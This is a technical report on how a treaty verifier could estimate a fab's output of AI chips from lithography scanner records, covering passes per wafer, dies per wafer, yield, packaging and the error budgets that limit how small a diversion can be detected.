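ASML has wafer counts for individual EUV scanners. In *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML conference slides, Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023) plot the most productive scanner's wafers per day for each week since 2018. They also count the scanners that exposed more than half a million wafers in a calendar year: one in 2020, 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. That count requires yearly totals for individual machines. They don't explain how ASML got the numbers, which could have come from the remote link, its engineers on site or the customers. ASML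 (2025) also reported in its annual report that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its newest machines, the High NA EUV scanners (0.55 NA), by the end of that year.

There is less evidence on DUV scanners, which matter more for chips made without EUV. One source is a master's thesis written with ASML data, *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems*. The wafer table holds the wafer during exposure and wears out over time. ASML wanted to know how long the tables last on its dry XT scanners, an older DUV type. It couldn't always tell when a table had been swapped, because customers sometimes fitted parts from other suppliers or skipped ASML's standard recovery procedure. The student had only 64 confirmed swaps, but adding "productivity data" to the diagnostic test results made it easier to find other swaps.

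ASML holds some measure of output for older DUV scanners, though the thesis abstract doesn't define it. ASML can also miss the replacement of a major part in one of its own machines, so a verifier shouldn't assume that the vendor knows everything that happens to a scanner after delivery.

The light source may provide another count. Cymer, which makes lasers for DUV scanners and now belongs to ASML, sold a service contract called OnPulse. Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* mentions round-the-clock remote monitoring, savings in the cost per pulse, and running costs that rise and fall with wafer production. To charge this way, Cymer would need a usage figure for each laser, most likely its pulse count. Cymer also launched SmartPulse, a tool that recorded the light source's behaviour for each wafer (Cymer 2011) and later for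 each field (Photonics Online 2015). But Cymer sold SmartPulse for chipmakers' own use, so the detailed records may have stayed in the fab. These descriptions are old, and the contracts may have changed.

ASML's job notice *Data science internship data analysis global support center* describes a DUV support group in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. Its interns use Python and Kusto, a language for searching large stores of logs, to look for early signs of trouble in machine data. Zero G Talent's *Data science internship improving machine state classification with machine learning*, a repost of another ASML notice, describes an internship to develop a model that infers a machine's state from event logs, its sequence of tasks and, where available, logbook entries. ASML already has such a model, and a reconciliation process corrects the states it assigns. A verifier could compare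 these corrected states with the fab's record of when the scanner was running.

PDF Solutions advertises secureWISE as a way for fabs to control access to process data and production recipes. Fabs can therefore block such files, and presumably many want to, but the advertising doesn't show which files any given fab blocks. The companies involved have sometimes been unsure who owns the data. ASML's chief information officer told Computable that, in the run-up to production of a new Apple chip, several people asked which data belonged to the supplier and which to the customer. ASML tightened its data governance as a result.

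Fabs sometimes share more data for joint development. Sytsma's slides mention tests with real machine and wafer data and with realistic customer data, and the neural network described in the previous section needed alignment and overlay measurements from the same wafers. These were special projects, so they don't show what ASML gets every night from an ordinary production scanner.

The table applies this evidence to the main kinds of scanner data.

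| Data | Does ASML receive it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed, per scanner | Yes for EUV, channel unknown; some measure of output for older DUV | Maas and colleagues; the wafer-table thesis |
| Event logs and machine states | Yes, from at least some scanners | ASML's job notices |
| Calibration and diagnostic tests | Yes, with gaps where customers use other suppliers | The wafer-table thesis |
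| Light-source pulses | Probably | Cymer's pricing |
| Dose and focus errors, per field | Unknown | No public source |
| Alignment offsets and height maps | Alignment data for some development work; otherwise unknown | ASML's work on predicting overlay |
| Lot and wafer identifiers | Unknown; entries in the event log might contain them | No public source |
| Recipes and reticle identifiers | Unknown; the fab can block the files | PDF Solutions |

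### What a verifier could get from each party

ASML could supply wafer totals by serial number, machine states, diagnostic results and a list of the scanners it has delivered. Its totals come from the same machines as the fab's logs, so they aren't an independent measurement, but they are useful because ASML may receive them before a fab can alter its logs. PDF Solutions advertises daily collection of log files from every tool. If ASML does collect them daily, a fab that later rewrote its logs would also have to explain why ASML's older copy was different.

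ASML could decline to share any of this data on the grounds that it belongs to customers, and a verifier would probably need the fab's consent or a legal order. If the fab blocks ASML from receiving the files that contain reticle identifiers, ASML can truthfully say that it doesn't know which chip a scanner was printing.

PDF Solutions, which operates the secureWISE network, could show which machines have connected and when files moved. It may also meter usage, since it told investors that secureWISE contributed to its volume-based revenue, though it didn't name the unit of volume. The company claims 99.904% availability for the secureWISE server, which allows about eight hours of outage a year, so an outage wouldn't explain a week without transfers from a busy fab. PDF Solutions could refuse access to the audit trail, and it probably can't provide the contents of old transfers.

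ASML is Dutch and PDF Solutions is American, so a Chinese party to an agreement might well object to a check on its fabs that relied on their records, or demand the same access to fabs elsewhere.

The fab can provide or withhold nearly everything, including the link between a reticle and a product, which neither company may have. It decides what goes into its archive and how long to keep it, and its administrators decide what ASML may download. If they narrow those permissions after an agreement takes effect, ASML's copy will become less useful even if no one alters a record. The verifier could ask for the permission settings at the start and require notice of any change.

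Even if ASML supplies only a total, a verifier can use it to check the fab's logs. Suppose the fab's logs for one immersion scanner show 180,000 wafer passes in a quarter, ASML's total for the same serial number is 200,000, and the operator's audit trail shows that log files left the fab on 88 of the 92 days. If ASML adds up the daily files, the four missing days would make its total too low, so they can't explain the extra 20,000. Test and calibration wafers might, if ASML counts them and the fab's production log leaves them out. The verifier would then ask the fab for its records of 20,000 test and calibration passes.

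## Estimating wafers from exposure counts

Dividing the number of wafer passes by the number of passes each finished wafer needs gives an estimate of finished wafers. The number of passes per finished wafer is hard to determine and can differ by a factor of two between processes.

### The formula

Suppose one class of scanner, such as EUV, made P wafer passes over some period. If a share q of those passes went to test and development wafers, the other P(1 − q) went to product wafers.

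A finished wafer needs n planned passes on that class of scanner. Reprinting a bad layer costs an extra pass. If there are r repeat passes for every planned one, a finished wafer uses n(1 + r) passes on average. The number of finished wafers, W, is therefore

W = P(1 − q) / (n(1 + r))

A hypothetical fab with ten EUV scanners, each making 2,000 passes a day, would make 600,000 passes in 30 days. If q is 10%, 540,000 of those passes went to product wafers. With n = 15 and r = 2%, each finished wafer used 15.3 passes, so the fab made about 35,300 wafers that month. With n = 20, the estimate falls to about 26,500.

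The formula assumes steady output. SemiAnalysis put the time to make a 5 nm wafer at about three months and expected 3 nm wafers to take much longer, so most of the passes in June belong to wafers that will leave the fab later. In a fab that is increasing production, W will be higher than the number of wafers finished so far. The formula also leaves out wafers that the fab scraps partway through, which use passes but never become product. A verifier could reduce the timing error by comparing totals over a year, and add the passes on scrapped wafers to q.

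### Why n matters most

The estimate of 35,300 wafers changes as follows when one input varies and the others are held fixed. The ranges for q and r are illustrative because very few public figures exist for either, and even fewer for individual process nodes.

| Input | Range | Finished wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Test and development share, q | 5% to 20% | 37,300 to 31,400 |
| Rework rate, r | 0% to 5% | 36,000 to 34,300 |
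| EUV passes per wafer, n | 10 to 25 | 52,900 to 21,200 |

An error of one percentage point in q or r changes the wafer estimate by about 1%. Changing the assumed number of passes from 15 to 16 changes it by 6%, and an outside analyst could easily be wrong by five passes.

Published values of n are mostly counts of EUV layers. For 5 nm chips, SemiWiki, a chip-industry site that discussed ASML's 2022 figures with an ASML manager, gives 10 or more. *Semiconductor Math*, a Live in the Future blog post relaying WikiChip estimates, implies about 14. Chen cites 15 in *Revisiting how many EUV wafers per day*, a forum post that predates his 2023 analysis.

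The 3 nm figures are further apart. SemiWiki gives about 20, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in a 2026 interview that a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 masks, 20 of them for EUV. But TSMC sells several versions of its 3 nm process. Live in the Future puts the original N3B at roughly 25 EUV layers and the cheaper N3E at about 19. AI chips also use more than one version. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists Google's TPU v7 on N3E and Amazon's Trainium3 on N3P. A declaration of "3 nm" alone would therefore not be enough to determine n.

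Live in the Future forecasts 20 to 22 layers at 2 nm, and Silicon Matter's *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* forecasts 20 or more. For the older 7 nm node, Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* compares nine EUV patterning steps with up to 34 steps when a fab has only DUV scanners.

| Process | EUV passes per wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with EUV | About 9 | Tom's Hardware |
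| 5 nm | 10 to 15 | SemiWiki; Live in the Future; Chen |
| 3 nm | 19 to 25 | SemiWiki; Patel; Live in the Future |
| 2 nm | 20 to 22 | Live in the Future; Silicon Matter |
| DRAM (memory), 2022 | About 5 | SemiWiki |

These are minimums when a fab prints one layer in several exposures, since each exposure may be a separate pass. SemiAnalysis once expected a 3 nm wafer to need 30 to 35 EUV exposures, and calculated that a fab with ten EUV scanners could make only about 15,000 wafers a month. That is 1,500 to 1,750 passes a day per scanner, not far below the 2,000 in the invented fab. Most of the difference between its 15,000 wafers and the 26,500 above comes from n.

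Deducing n from outside doesn't work well either. ASML's planning rule is that one EUV scanner can print one layer on about 45,000 wafers a month. In his forum post, Chen assumed that Samsung and TSMC each had about 30 EUV scanners, and divided each fleet's monthly capacity under this rule by the company's reported monthly wafer output. For Samsung, with a target of 150,000 wafers, he got nine layers, which sounded right to him. For TSMC, with 60,000 wafers, he got 22 or 23, although other reports said 15. Another user replied that Samsung's capacity would be no more than 40,000 wafers, and the same method gives 34 layers with that number. Chen also conceded that 30 scanners each was too many, because ASML had shipped only 57 of the relevant model in total.

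n can even change while the process stays the same. Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on High NA scanners as well as 0.33 NA ones, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). A wafer that gets those layers on a High NA machine makes fewer passes on the 0.33 NA machines, so the verifier has to combine the records of both.

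Many fabs also run several products through the same scanners. For two products, the formula becomes

n₁W₁ + n₂W₂ = P(1 − q) / (1 + r)

which is one equation with two unknowns. In the invented fab the right-hand side is about 529,000. If the fab made 10,000 wafers that need 20 passes, it had enough passes left for about 22,000 wafers that need 15. If it made 20,000 of the first kind, it had enough for only about 8,600 of the second. The total can't tell these cases apart, and the verifier would need reticle or layer identifiers to split it.

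DUV scanners provide a second estimate. If a 3 nm wafer uses 70 masks and 20 are for EUV, about 50 are for DUV. The 26,500 wafers a month would then need about 1.35 million DUV passes, or 45,000 a day. Chen puts an immersion scanner's throughput at 4,000 to 6,000 wafers a day, so the fab would need the equivalent of 8 to 11 of them for production alone. If the DUV records showed twice as many passes on the same product, the verifier would have good reason to question the EUV total.

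### The ceiling from rated throughput

A verifier without a pass count can still calculate a fab's maximum possible output from the number of scanners and their rated speed. Ten NXE:3600D scanners running nonstop for 30 days at 160 wafers an hour would make 1.15 million passes. With n = 15 and no test wafers or rework, that is 76,800 wafers, more than twice the estimate for the invented fab.

| Scanner | Rated wafers an hour | Dose, mJ/cm² | Passes in 24 hours at that rate |
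|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400C (EUV) | 135 | 30 | 3,240 |
| NXE:3600D (EUV) | 160 | 30 | 3,840 |
| NXE:3800E (EUV) | 220 | 30 | 5,280 |
| EXE:5200B (High NA EUV) | 175, or 135 when it stitches half-fields | 50 | 4,200 or 3,240 |
| NXT:2100i (immersion DUV) | 295 | Not given | 7,080 |

The figures for the EXE:5200B and the NXT:2100i come from Tom's Hardware. A High NA scanner prints a field half the usual size, so it has to join two exposures to make a full-size field. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) reports that the EXE:5200B reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance testing. ASML is also developing faster 0.33 NA machines, including the NXE:3800F, which Tom's Hardware lists at 260 or more wafers an hour for 2027–2028.

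Upgrades can raise a scanner's maximum throughput after delivery. The NXE:3800E began at 195 wafers an hour, and ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025) mentions a large number of field upgrades to 220. Maas and colleagues report that ASML got an NXE:3600D to 185 wafers an hour at 30 mJ/cm² with a more reflective collector, the mirror that gathers light from the source. A verifier who relied on the model number alone could therefore set the maximum too low and accuse an honest fab because its output looked impossible.

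Far more often, the real figure is well below the rating. ASML rates its EUV scanners on a standard job of 96 full fields, and a fab may need a higher dose than the 30 mJ/cm² in that job. A rough model for the time per wafer, t, has one part that stays constant and one that grows with dose:

t = a + bD

where D is the dose, a covers work such as loading and moving the wafer, and b is the extra exposure time for each mJ/cm². The NXE:3400C provides two points for fitting it. Cutress (2019), in *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, gives a peak of 175 wafers an hour, and ASML's later figure at 30 mJ/cm² is 135. If the 175 refers to 20 mJ/cm², the dose at which ASML used to quote throughput, then a is about 8.4 seconds and b about 0.61. At 60 mJ/cm², a wafer would take 45 seconds and the scanner would do only about 80 an hour.

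The collector also gets dirty. Chen reports in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* that it lost 10% after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of firing. A commenter on the post pointed out that operators can keep the dose constant by scanning more slowly, which reduces throughput.

Availability, the share of time a scanner is fit to run, reduces output further. Chen gives a range of 75% to 95% across EUV scanners by mid-2021. The next year SemiWiki put the average at a little under 90%, with about 93% for the NXE:3600D and 95% for DUV scanners. High NA machines are less mature. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, puts their availability at 84% in July 2026, against a target of 90% for the fourth quarter. An available scanner can also stand idle because no lot has arrived.

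Even on their best reported days, scanners expose fewer wafers than their rated throughput implies. Maas and colleagues report that one NXE:3600D exposed over 3,000 wafers on a day in February 2022, and that a single scanner averaged over 2,900 a day for a week that June. The one-day record is 78% of the 3,840 wafers that a scanner would expose in 24 hours at the rated 160 an hour. Planning figures are lower. ASML's rule gives 1,500 passes a day, and Patel's assumption of 75 wafers an hour at 90% uptime gives 1,620.

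Fabs also get better at running their machines. *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (Shilov, 2024) reports that TSMC doubled the daily wafers per EUV scanner between 2019 and 2023, partly by changing the dose and the photoresist. So if a fab's passes per scanner rise by a third in a year, the verifier should ask about its processes before suspecting the log.

### ASML's fleet totals and Chen's puzzle

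Anyone can try this kind of inference on ASML's published totals for its EUV scanners. Maas and colleagues report a cumulative total of 59 million wafers exposed by the end of 2021, 111 million by the end of 2022, and 124 million by the end of March 2023. These totals cover all customers, and ASML's slides don't define "wafers exposed".

Chen had an earlier set of these totals, which ran to the end of 2022. He used his fitted curve to estimate output in the last quarter of that year, then divided by 90 days and by the average of cumulative scanner shipments at the start and end of the quarter. He got 904 wafers a day per scanner.

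The curve doesn't seem to have distorted his estimate. Without it, the rise of 52 million in ASML's totals over 2022 works out to about 945 a day for each shipped scanner. The first quarter of 2023 gives about 780.

Chen found 904 wafers a day surprisingly low because it is less than 40 an hour, while published throughputs are 120 to 180 an hour. He considered idle scanners, long maintenance, and doses above 100 mJ/cm² as possible explanations. He also wondered whether ASML counts a production wafer only once, however many layers the scanners print on it. He then worked out three scenarios in which scanners run production wafers at 120 an hour and development wafers at 128.

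| Scenario | Time on production, development and idle | Production wafers a month | EUV exposures per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production is a fifth of all wafers | 20%, 20%, 60% | 933,333 | 15 |
| World output scaled up from TSMC's | 5.3%, 28%, 67% | 247,333 | 57 |
| Same, allowing for lost wafers | 9%, 26%, 65% | 420,000, of which 250,000 are good | 33 |

Chen considered about 250,000 wafers a month realistic because TSMC reportedly made up to 150,000, which he took to be 60% of the world total. In 2020, TSMC had claimed about 60% of all EUV wafers to date, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*. To explain the 57 exposures, Chen suggested that 14 layers might get four exposures each and one layer a single exposure. He concluded that, if the scanners really ran at 120 an hour or more, the fleet was idle more than 60% of the time and fabs were exposing some EUV layers several times.

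Production makes up between 5.3% and 20% of the total wafers in the scenarios, so development would have to make up the remaining 80% to 94.7%. Chen had no measurement of development work.

The scenarios also require too many scanner hours. Multiplying monthly wafers by exposures per wafer gives about 14 million production exposures a month in each scenario. At 120 exposures an hour, the 172 scanners in Chen's average would each have to run for more than 22 hours a day, which leaves no room for 60% idle time. Adding the development work takes the total past 24 hours. Chen's 904 wafers a day also implies about 14 million wafers for the whole quarter, so he may have divided a quarter's exposures by a month's wafers.

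If ASML counts wafer passes, the fleet made about 4.67 million a month. Dividing that by Chen's 247,333 wafers gives 19 EUV passes per wafer, or 15 if a fifth of the passes went to development wafers. Both are ordinary values for 5 nm and 3 nm chips, and neither requires 57 exposures. The check is rough, because the wafer count of about 250,000 is itself a guess and the fleet also prints memory wafers, which need far fewer passes. But the pass reading fits much better than Chen's alternative. Counting passes is also the simplest way to get a fleet total, because ASML can add up the counts from each scanner. To count each wafer only once, it would have to match wafers across its customers' machines.

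The low average, which counting passes doesn't explain, is probably due in part to wide variation in output across the fleet. The 51 scanners that exposed more than half a million wafers each in 2022 account for at least 25.5 million of that year's 52 million. The other scanners, about 100 on average over the year, can have averaged at most about 730 wafers a day each. Many of those were new, since ASML shipped 54 machines that year and Chen's method counts a machine from the moment it ships. The fleet average of 904 a day is therefore a poor guide to any one fab, and a busy fab could truthfully report twice as much.

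### The newest totals and the unit they count

For 0.33 NA scanners, the 124 million of March 2023 appears to be the latest public total. The newer totals cover High NA machines. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* gives 500,000 wafers by December 2025, and Van Gerven reports more than 1.35 million "wafer exposures" by mid-July 2026, with ten machines running at four customers. The increase is roughly 4,000 a day, or about 400 per machine. At 135 wafers an hour and 84% availability, each machine could have exposed about 2,700 a day, so an estimate based on the number of High NA scanners and their rated speed would have been too high by a factor of nearly seven.

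TrendForce, reporting on the same ASML presentation, says the machines have exposed more than 1.35 million "wafers". A development wafer that went through three times would count as three exposures but only one wafer. A week later, ASML (2026) and Intel announced that Intel had "processed" more than one million wafers with High NA, a figure that covers early tool certification and testing, research and development, and volume production on some layers. That figure isn't enough to calculate q or the number of finished processors.

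TSMC's figures have a similar problem. Shilov reports that TSMC had ten times as many EUV scanners in 2023 as in 2019, processed twice as many wafers per scanner per day, and produced 30 times as many EUV wafers. The first two figures imply only a 20-fold increase in output. The 2019 scanners may not have run for the whole year, or the output may use a different unit, but the published figures aren't enough to determine the cause.

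In a press release this hardly matters, but in a treaty it would. If the invented fab reported 600,000 "wafers exposed", a reader could take that as 600,000 passes, which is 35,300 finished wafers at n = 15, or as 600,000 separate wafers, which is 17 times as many. A definition would have to settle at least these points:

- whether a wafer counts at every pass or once in its life
- whether a stitched High NA layer, with its two half-field exposures, counts once or twice
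- whether reworked and aborted exposures count
- whether test, calibration and development wafers count, and who decides which wafers those are
- whether the date is that of the pass or that of the finished wafer

The simplest choice would be to report every pass and label it, so that the verifier can do the sorting.

### Counting by wafer identifier

The verifier has to guess much less if each pass comes with a wafer identifier and a layer identifier. The verifier can then group the passes by wafer, remove repeats of the same layer, and see how far each wafer got through the process. Here are three invented wafers from a process with 15 EUV layers.

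| Wafer | Layers in the EUV records | Passes | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 15, with layer 7 twice | 16 | Completed its EUV layers after one rework |
| B | Layers 1 to 4 | 4 | Still in production, or scrapped |
| C | Layer 3 only, 30 times | 30 | Test wafer that the fab strips and reuses |

With q = 10%, r = 2% and n = 15, the formula would give an estimate of about three finished wafers from these 50 passes, but the identifiers show that only one wafer has been through all its EUV layers. The verifier can get n, q and r from the records instead of assuming values for them. For mixed production, the sequence of layers also distinguishes a wafer that needs 15 passes from one that needs 20.

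ASML's total for each scanner is still a useful check. If it is higher than the sum of the passes listed by identifier, some passes are not linked to a wafer.

Counting this way requires records from every scanner that might have printed one of the layers, including High NA machines where a fab uses them interchangeably with 0.33 NA ones. To count finished wafers, the verifier should look for the last lithography layer of any kind rather than the last EUV layer. Wafer A has completed its EUV layers, but it may still need weeks of wiring layers on DUV scanners, and the fab could scrap it during that time.

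Identifiers also have to stay the same throughout production. If the fab relabelled wafer A after layer 8, the records would show two incomplete wafers, one with layers only up to 8 and the other with only the later layers. The verifier would need the host's record of the change to link them.

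## Estimating AI chips from wafers, and the smallest diversion that would show

To convert 35,300 wafers a month into a number of AI chips, a verifier needs to know how many dies (individual chips) fit on a wafer and what share of them work (the yield). The exposure log can supply the number of dies but no information about yield, the larger source of error, because scanners don't test circuits.

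### Dies per wafer

A common formula estimates how many whole dies fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer = π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that would hang over the edge. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, has a die of 814 mm², according to TechPowerUp. For a 300 mm wafer, the two terms are 86.8 and 23.4, which leaves 63 whole dies.

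The formula ignores the die's shape and the position of the grid on the wafer. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (De Vries, 2005) compared several versions with exact counts and gave coefficients that make them accurate enough. But the grid's position alone can change the count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes that the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable. With that margin, 67 dies measuring 26 by 31.3 mm fit if one sits exactly in the centre, 64 if the grid moves up by half a die, and 62 if it moves sideways by half a die instead.

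Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole wafer, counts 72 H100-like dies per wafer, and *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) uses the same number. None of the positions above reaches 72. A verifier who used 72 instead of 63 would overestimate output by 14%.

The field layout in the exposure log shows how many whole dies fit on a wafer, so there is no need to choose an estimate. The largest field is 858 mm², which has room for only one 814 mm² die, so each field that lies wholly on the wafer contains one die. The log may also list partial fields, which fabs often expose at the wafer's edge to keep the surface even for later steps. The field coordinates show which fields are partial, so these can be left out of the count.

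This shortcut fails for smaller dies, because partial fields at the wafer's edge can contain whole dies. If four dies of 13 by 15.65 mm share each field in the centred layout, the 67 complete fields hold 268 dies and the partial fields hold another 28 whole ones. Counting only complete fields would miss almost a tenth of the total. The verifier needs the number of dies per field and their positions, which come from the job file or the reticle's design.

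High NA scanners cause a different error. Their fields are half the usual size, so 67 large dies would appear as 134 fields. The verifier can avoid this by taking the layout from a layer of the same wafer that a DUV or 0.33 NA scanner printed.

### Yield

An outside estimate of yield usually starts from the density of defects. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses the negative binomial model, which in its usual form is

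Y = (1 + SD/α)^(−α)

where Y is the yield, D the number of defects per unit area, and α a measure of how evenly they spread (a low α means they cluster). Cerebras cites a reported density of about 0.001 defects per mm² for TSMC's 5 nm process. An 814 mm² die then has 0.81 defects on average. With α = 3, an assumed value, 49% of the dies have none.

Many dies with defects can still be sold. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* reports that the full H100 design has 144 processing blocks but the main version ships with 132, so a die can have up to 12 dead blocks. Spheron, a cloud company, says that Nvidia sells dies with fewer than 132 working blocks as a version with 114. If a defect in half of the die's area only disables a block that the product can spare, the same model gives a yield of 68%. A declared yield is therefore ambiguous unless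 the declaration states which versions count as working chips.

The number of processors that a given wafer count implies also depends on die size. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from several smaller dies, examines an 800 mm² processor that a designer could make in one piece or split. At the same defect density, a wafer of undivided 814 mm² dies gives about 33 defect-free processors. Splitting each die into four gives about 61, before packaging losses, because one defect then ruins only a quarter of a processor.

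Epoch puts the yield of advanced AI dies at 50% to 85%. At 63 dies each, the invented fab's 35,300 wafers a month would produce 1.1 million to 1.9 million working dies. The rest of this section assumes a 60% yield, which gives about 38 good dies a wafer, or 1.33 million a month.

A fab could hide chips without altering its scanner records by understating its yield. If the true yield is 60% and the fab declares 57%, about 67,000 good dies a month go undeclared.

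The missing data come from wafer testing. After the fab finishes the last layer, a machine touches fine probes to each die, runs test signals through it, and gives it a code for pass, fail, or usable as a reduced version. These codes form a map of the wafer. The fab or an outside test company runs the machine, and the chip's designer usually receives the maps, so a second copy should exist outside the fab.

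A verifier could also require the fab to keep its rejected dies. If the fab falsely reported a 57% yield, its maps would show about 957,000 rejects a month, 7% of them good. If the good dies were still among the rejects, retesting 60 at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the fab had already removed them, it would have 67,000 fewer rejects than the maps showed.

### From dies to accelerators

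The H100 has one large logic die. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation puts two in each package, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The number of finished accelerators is therefore

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield / dies per accelerator

Packaging yield falls as the number of parts rises. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) assumes that manufacturers assemble only tested, working dies and that each attachment succeeds 99% of the time. A package with two logic dies and eight memory stacks would then succeed about 90% of the time. A failure usually wastes the good dies inside. At that rate, and with two logic dies in each, the invented fab's 1.33 million dies would become about 600,000 accelerators.

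The invented fab is very large. It makes 424,000 wafers a year, while Epoch's estimates imply that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used roughly 350,000 to 380,000 advanced logic wafers for AI chips in 2025. In a fab a tenth the size, the same percentage error would hide a tenth as many dies.

Memory and packaging provide a cross-check on the number of logic dies. Epoch estimates that the four companies used about 10% of advanced logic capacity in 2025, but about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method for AI chips. A diversion equal to 5% of AI logic wafers would therefore be about 0.5% of all advanced wafers, and easy to miss among wafers for phone processors. But turning 67,000 diverted dies into two-die accelerators would take about 267,000 memory stacks, which are much scarcer.

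This kind of accounting has already detected a large flow. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch subtracted the four companies' estimated HBM use from estimated supply and found that 36% was left over, worth about $2.65 billion. That coincided with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of December. The leftover fell to 15% in the next quarter. This is encouraging, but a third of world supply is much easier to detect than a small diversion, and Epoch warns that quarterly leftovers also include unused capacity and model error. A party could also store its diverted dies until it had memory for them.

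### What a 5% error hides

If the verifier knows the dies per wafer and the yield exactly, a 5% standard error in the wafer count equals 1,765 wafers a month, or about 67,000 good dies.

A verifier can't raise an alarm at every gap of that size, because honest fabs would often trigger it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the verifier has to set the alarm at 1.64 standard errors, or about 110,000 dies, to keep false alarms to 5% of honest months. A diversion of 67,000 dies would trigger that alarm only about a quarter of the time. A diversion would have to reach 3.3 standard errors, or about 220,000 dies a month, to have a 95% chance of being detected.

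Comparing this with a large AI cluster helps show whether it is good enough. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, with data to 1 October 2026, lists 550,000 Nvidia GPUs deployed at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, a number that comes from a post by Elon Musk. All of them are Blackwell GPUs, which have two large dies each. After packaging losses, 67,000 dies would make about 30,000 such GPUs, or 5% to 6% of Colossus 2. If the fab hid that many every month for a year, it would have about 360,000 GPUs, more than the 302,400 that Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in November 2026.

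A violator might not need a site that large. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. One month's 67,000 dies, made into H100s, could fill about six sites of that size. The largest cluster's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a diversion of fixed size would equal a shrinking share of it. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power over time, in which case a tolerance that was safe when the parties signed might become too loose.

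### Errors that fade and errors that don't

Longer observation helps with some errors. If the fab makes N good dies a month, and the monthly estimate has a random error u and a systematic error s, both as shares of output, the standard error over m months is

σ = N √(m u² + m² s²)

Random errors partly cancel because some months come out too high and others too low, but a systematic error has the same sign every month, so it accumulates.

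| Monthly error | Dies, one month | Share of output, 12 months | Dies, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random | 67,000 | 1.4% | 231,000 |
| 5% systematic | 67,000 | 5% | 801,000 |
| 5% random and 2% systematic | 72,000 | 2.5% | 395,000 |

The number of dies that could be hidden rises over the year in every row, even where the percentage falls. The verifier still becomes more likely to catch a steady diversion, because the diverted total grows twelvefold over the year while the random error grows only about 3.5-fold.

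Over longer periods, timing errors from unfinished wafers shrink fastest relative to output, because they don't accumulate. An uncertainty of 5% of one month's output is about 0.4% of a year's. This is partly why Epoch trusts its annual component balances more than its quarterly ones.

If the assumed number of passes per wafer is wrong, the error repeats every month and doesn't average out. Epoch's wafer estimates show a similar pattern. Epoch divides TSMC's revenue from 3 nm wafers by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer. Its results for the four quarters of 2025 were 13%, 6%, 11% and 4% above SemiAnalysis' estimates, and its total for the year was about 8% above. Epoch suggests that the fixed price may explain the gap, though SemiAnalysis' estimates could be wrong instead.

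Yield estimates contain both kinds of error. Differences between lots average out, but an assumed yield that is too low understates output every month. Yield also tends to rise as a process matures, so a figure that was right last year may be too low now.

### Which extra records help most

If the errors are independent, the verifier can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The error budget below uses made-up but plausible values for one month at the invented fab.

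| Source of error | Scanner pass counts and public estimates | With extra records | Over longer periods | Record that reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per wafer, test share, rework | 7% | 1% | Mostly persists | Wafer and layer identifiers |
| Unfinished and scrapped wafers | 5% | 1% | Mostly fades | Wafer starts and completions |
| Dies per wafer | 4% | 0% | Persists | Field layout |
| Yield | 17% | 1% | Mostly persists | Wafer test maps |
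| Combined | 19% | 1.7% | | |
| Combined, in dies a month | 260,000 | 23,000 | | |

Adding test results alone would reduce the combined error the most, from 19% to under 10%. The exposure log already contains the field layout, but using it barely helps while yield is unknown. With both test results and field layout, the error is about 9%, or 116,000 dies, and nearly all of it comes from the wafer count.

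Wafer starts and the identifiers then become the most useful additions. The fab records each blank wafer that enters production, and each one must later be accounted for as finished, scrapped or still in progress. Invoices from blank-wafer suppliers provide an outside check on the total. With all the records, the error falls to 23,000 dies a month, and the verifier would detect a diversion of about 76,000 with 95% probability.

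Packaging counts don't appear in the table because they cover what happens to the dies after testing. A fab could report every good die and then send some to an undeclared packaging plant. To catch this, the verifier would compare the number of good dies on the test maps with the number in finished packages, failed packages and storage. The dates have to match as well. Epoch assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks.

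The statistical limits above apply to totals, but a verifier with identifiers can also look for particular wafers and dies that are missing. Many chips carry an electronic identifier that gives their lot, wafer and position. If an accelerator's identifier pointed to wafer 7 of a given lot, the verifier could look up the die's position on the test map and the wafer's passes in the exposure logs. If the map marked that die as failed but the accelerator worked, that would be evidence of a false record, however small the diversion.

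## Inferring process node and product from recipes and reticle identifiers

The chip estimates above depend on knowing which wafers carry AI chips. A recipe's optical settings depend mostly on how fine the pattern is, so they indicate the process node, but every product on that node uses nearly the same settings. The verifier needs field layouts and reticle identifiers to tell products apart, and also needs evidence from outside the scanner to identify what each product is.

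### Working back from the optics to the pattern

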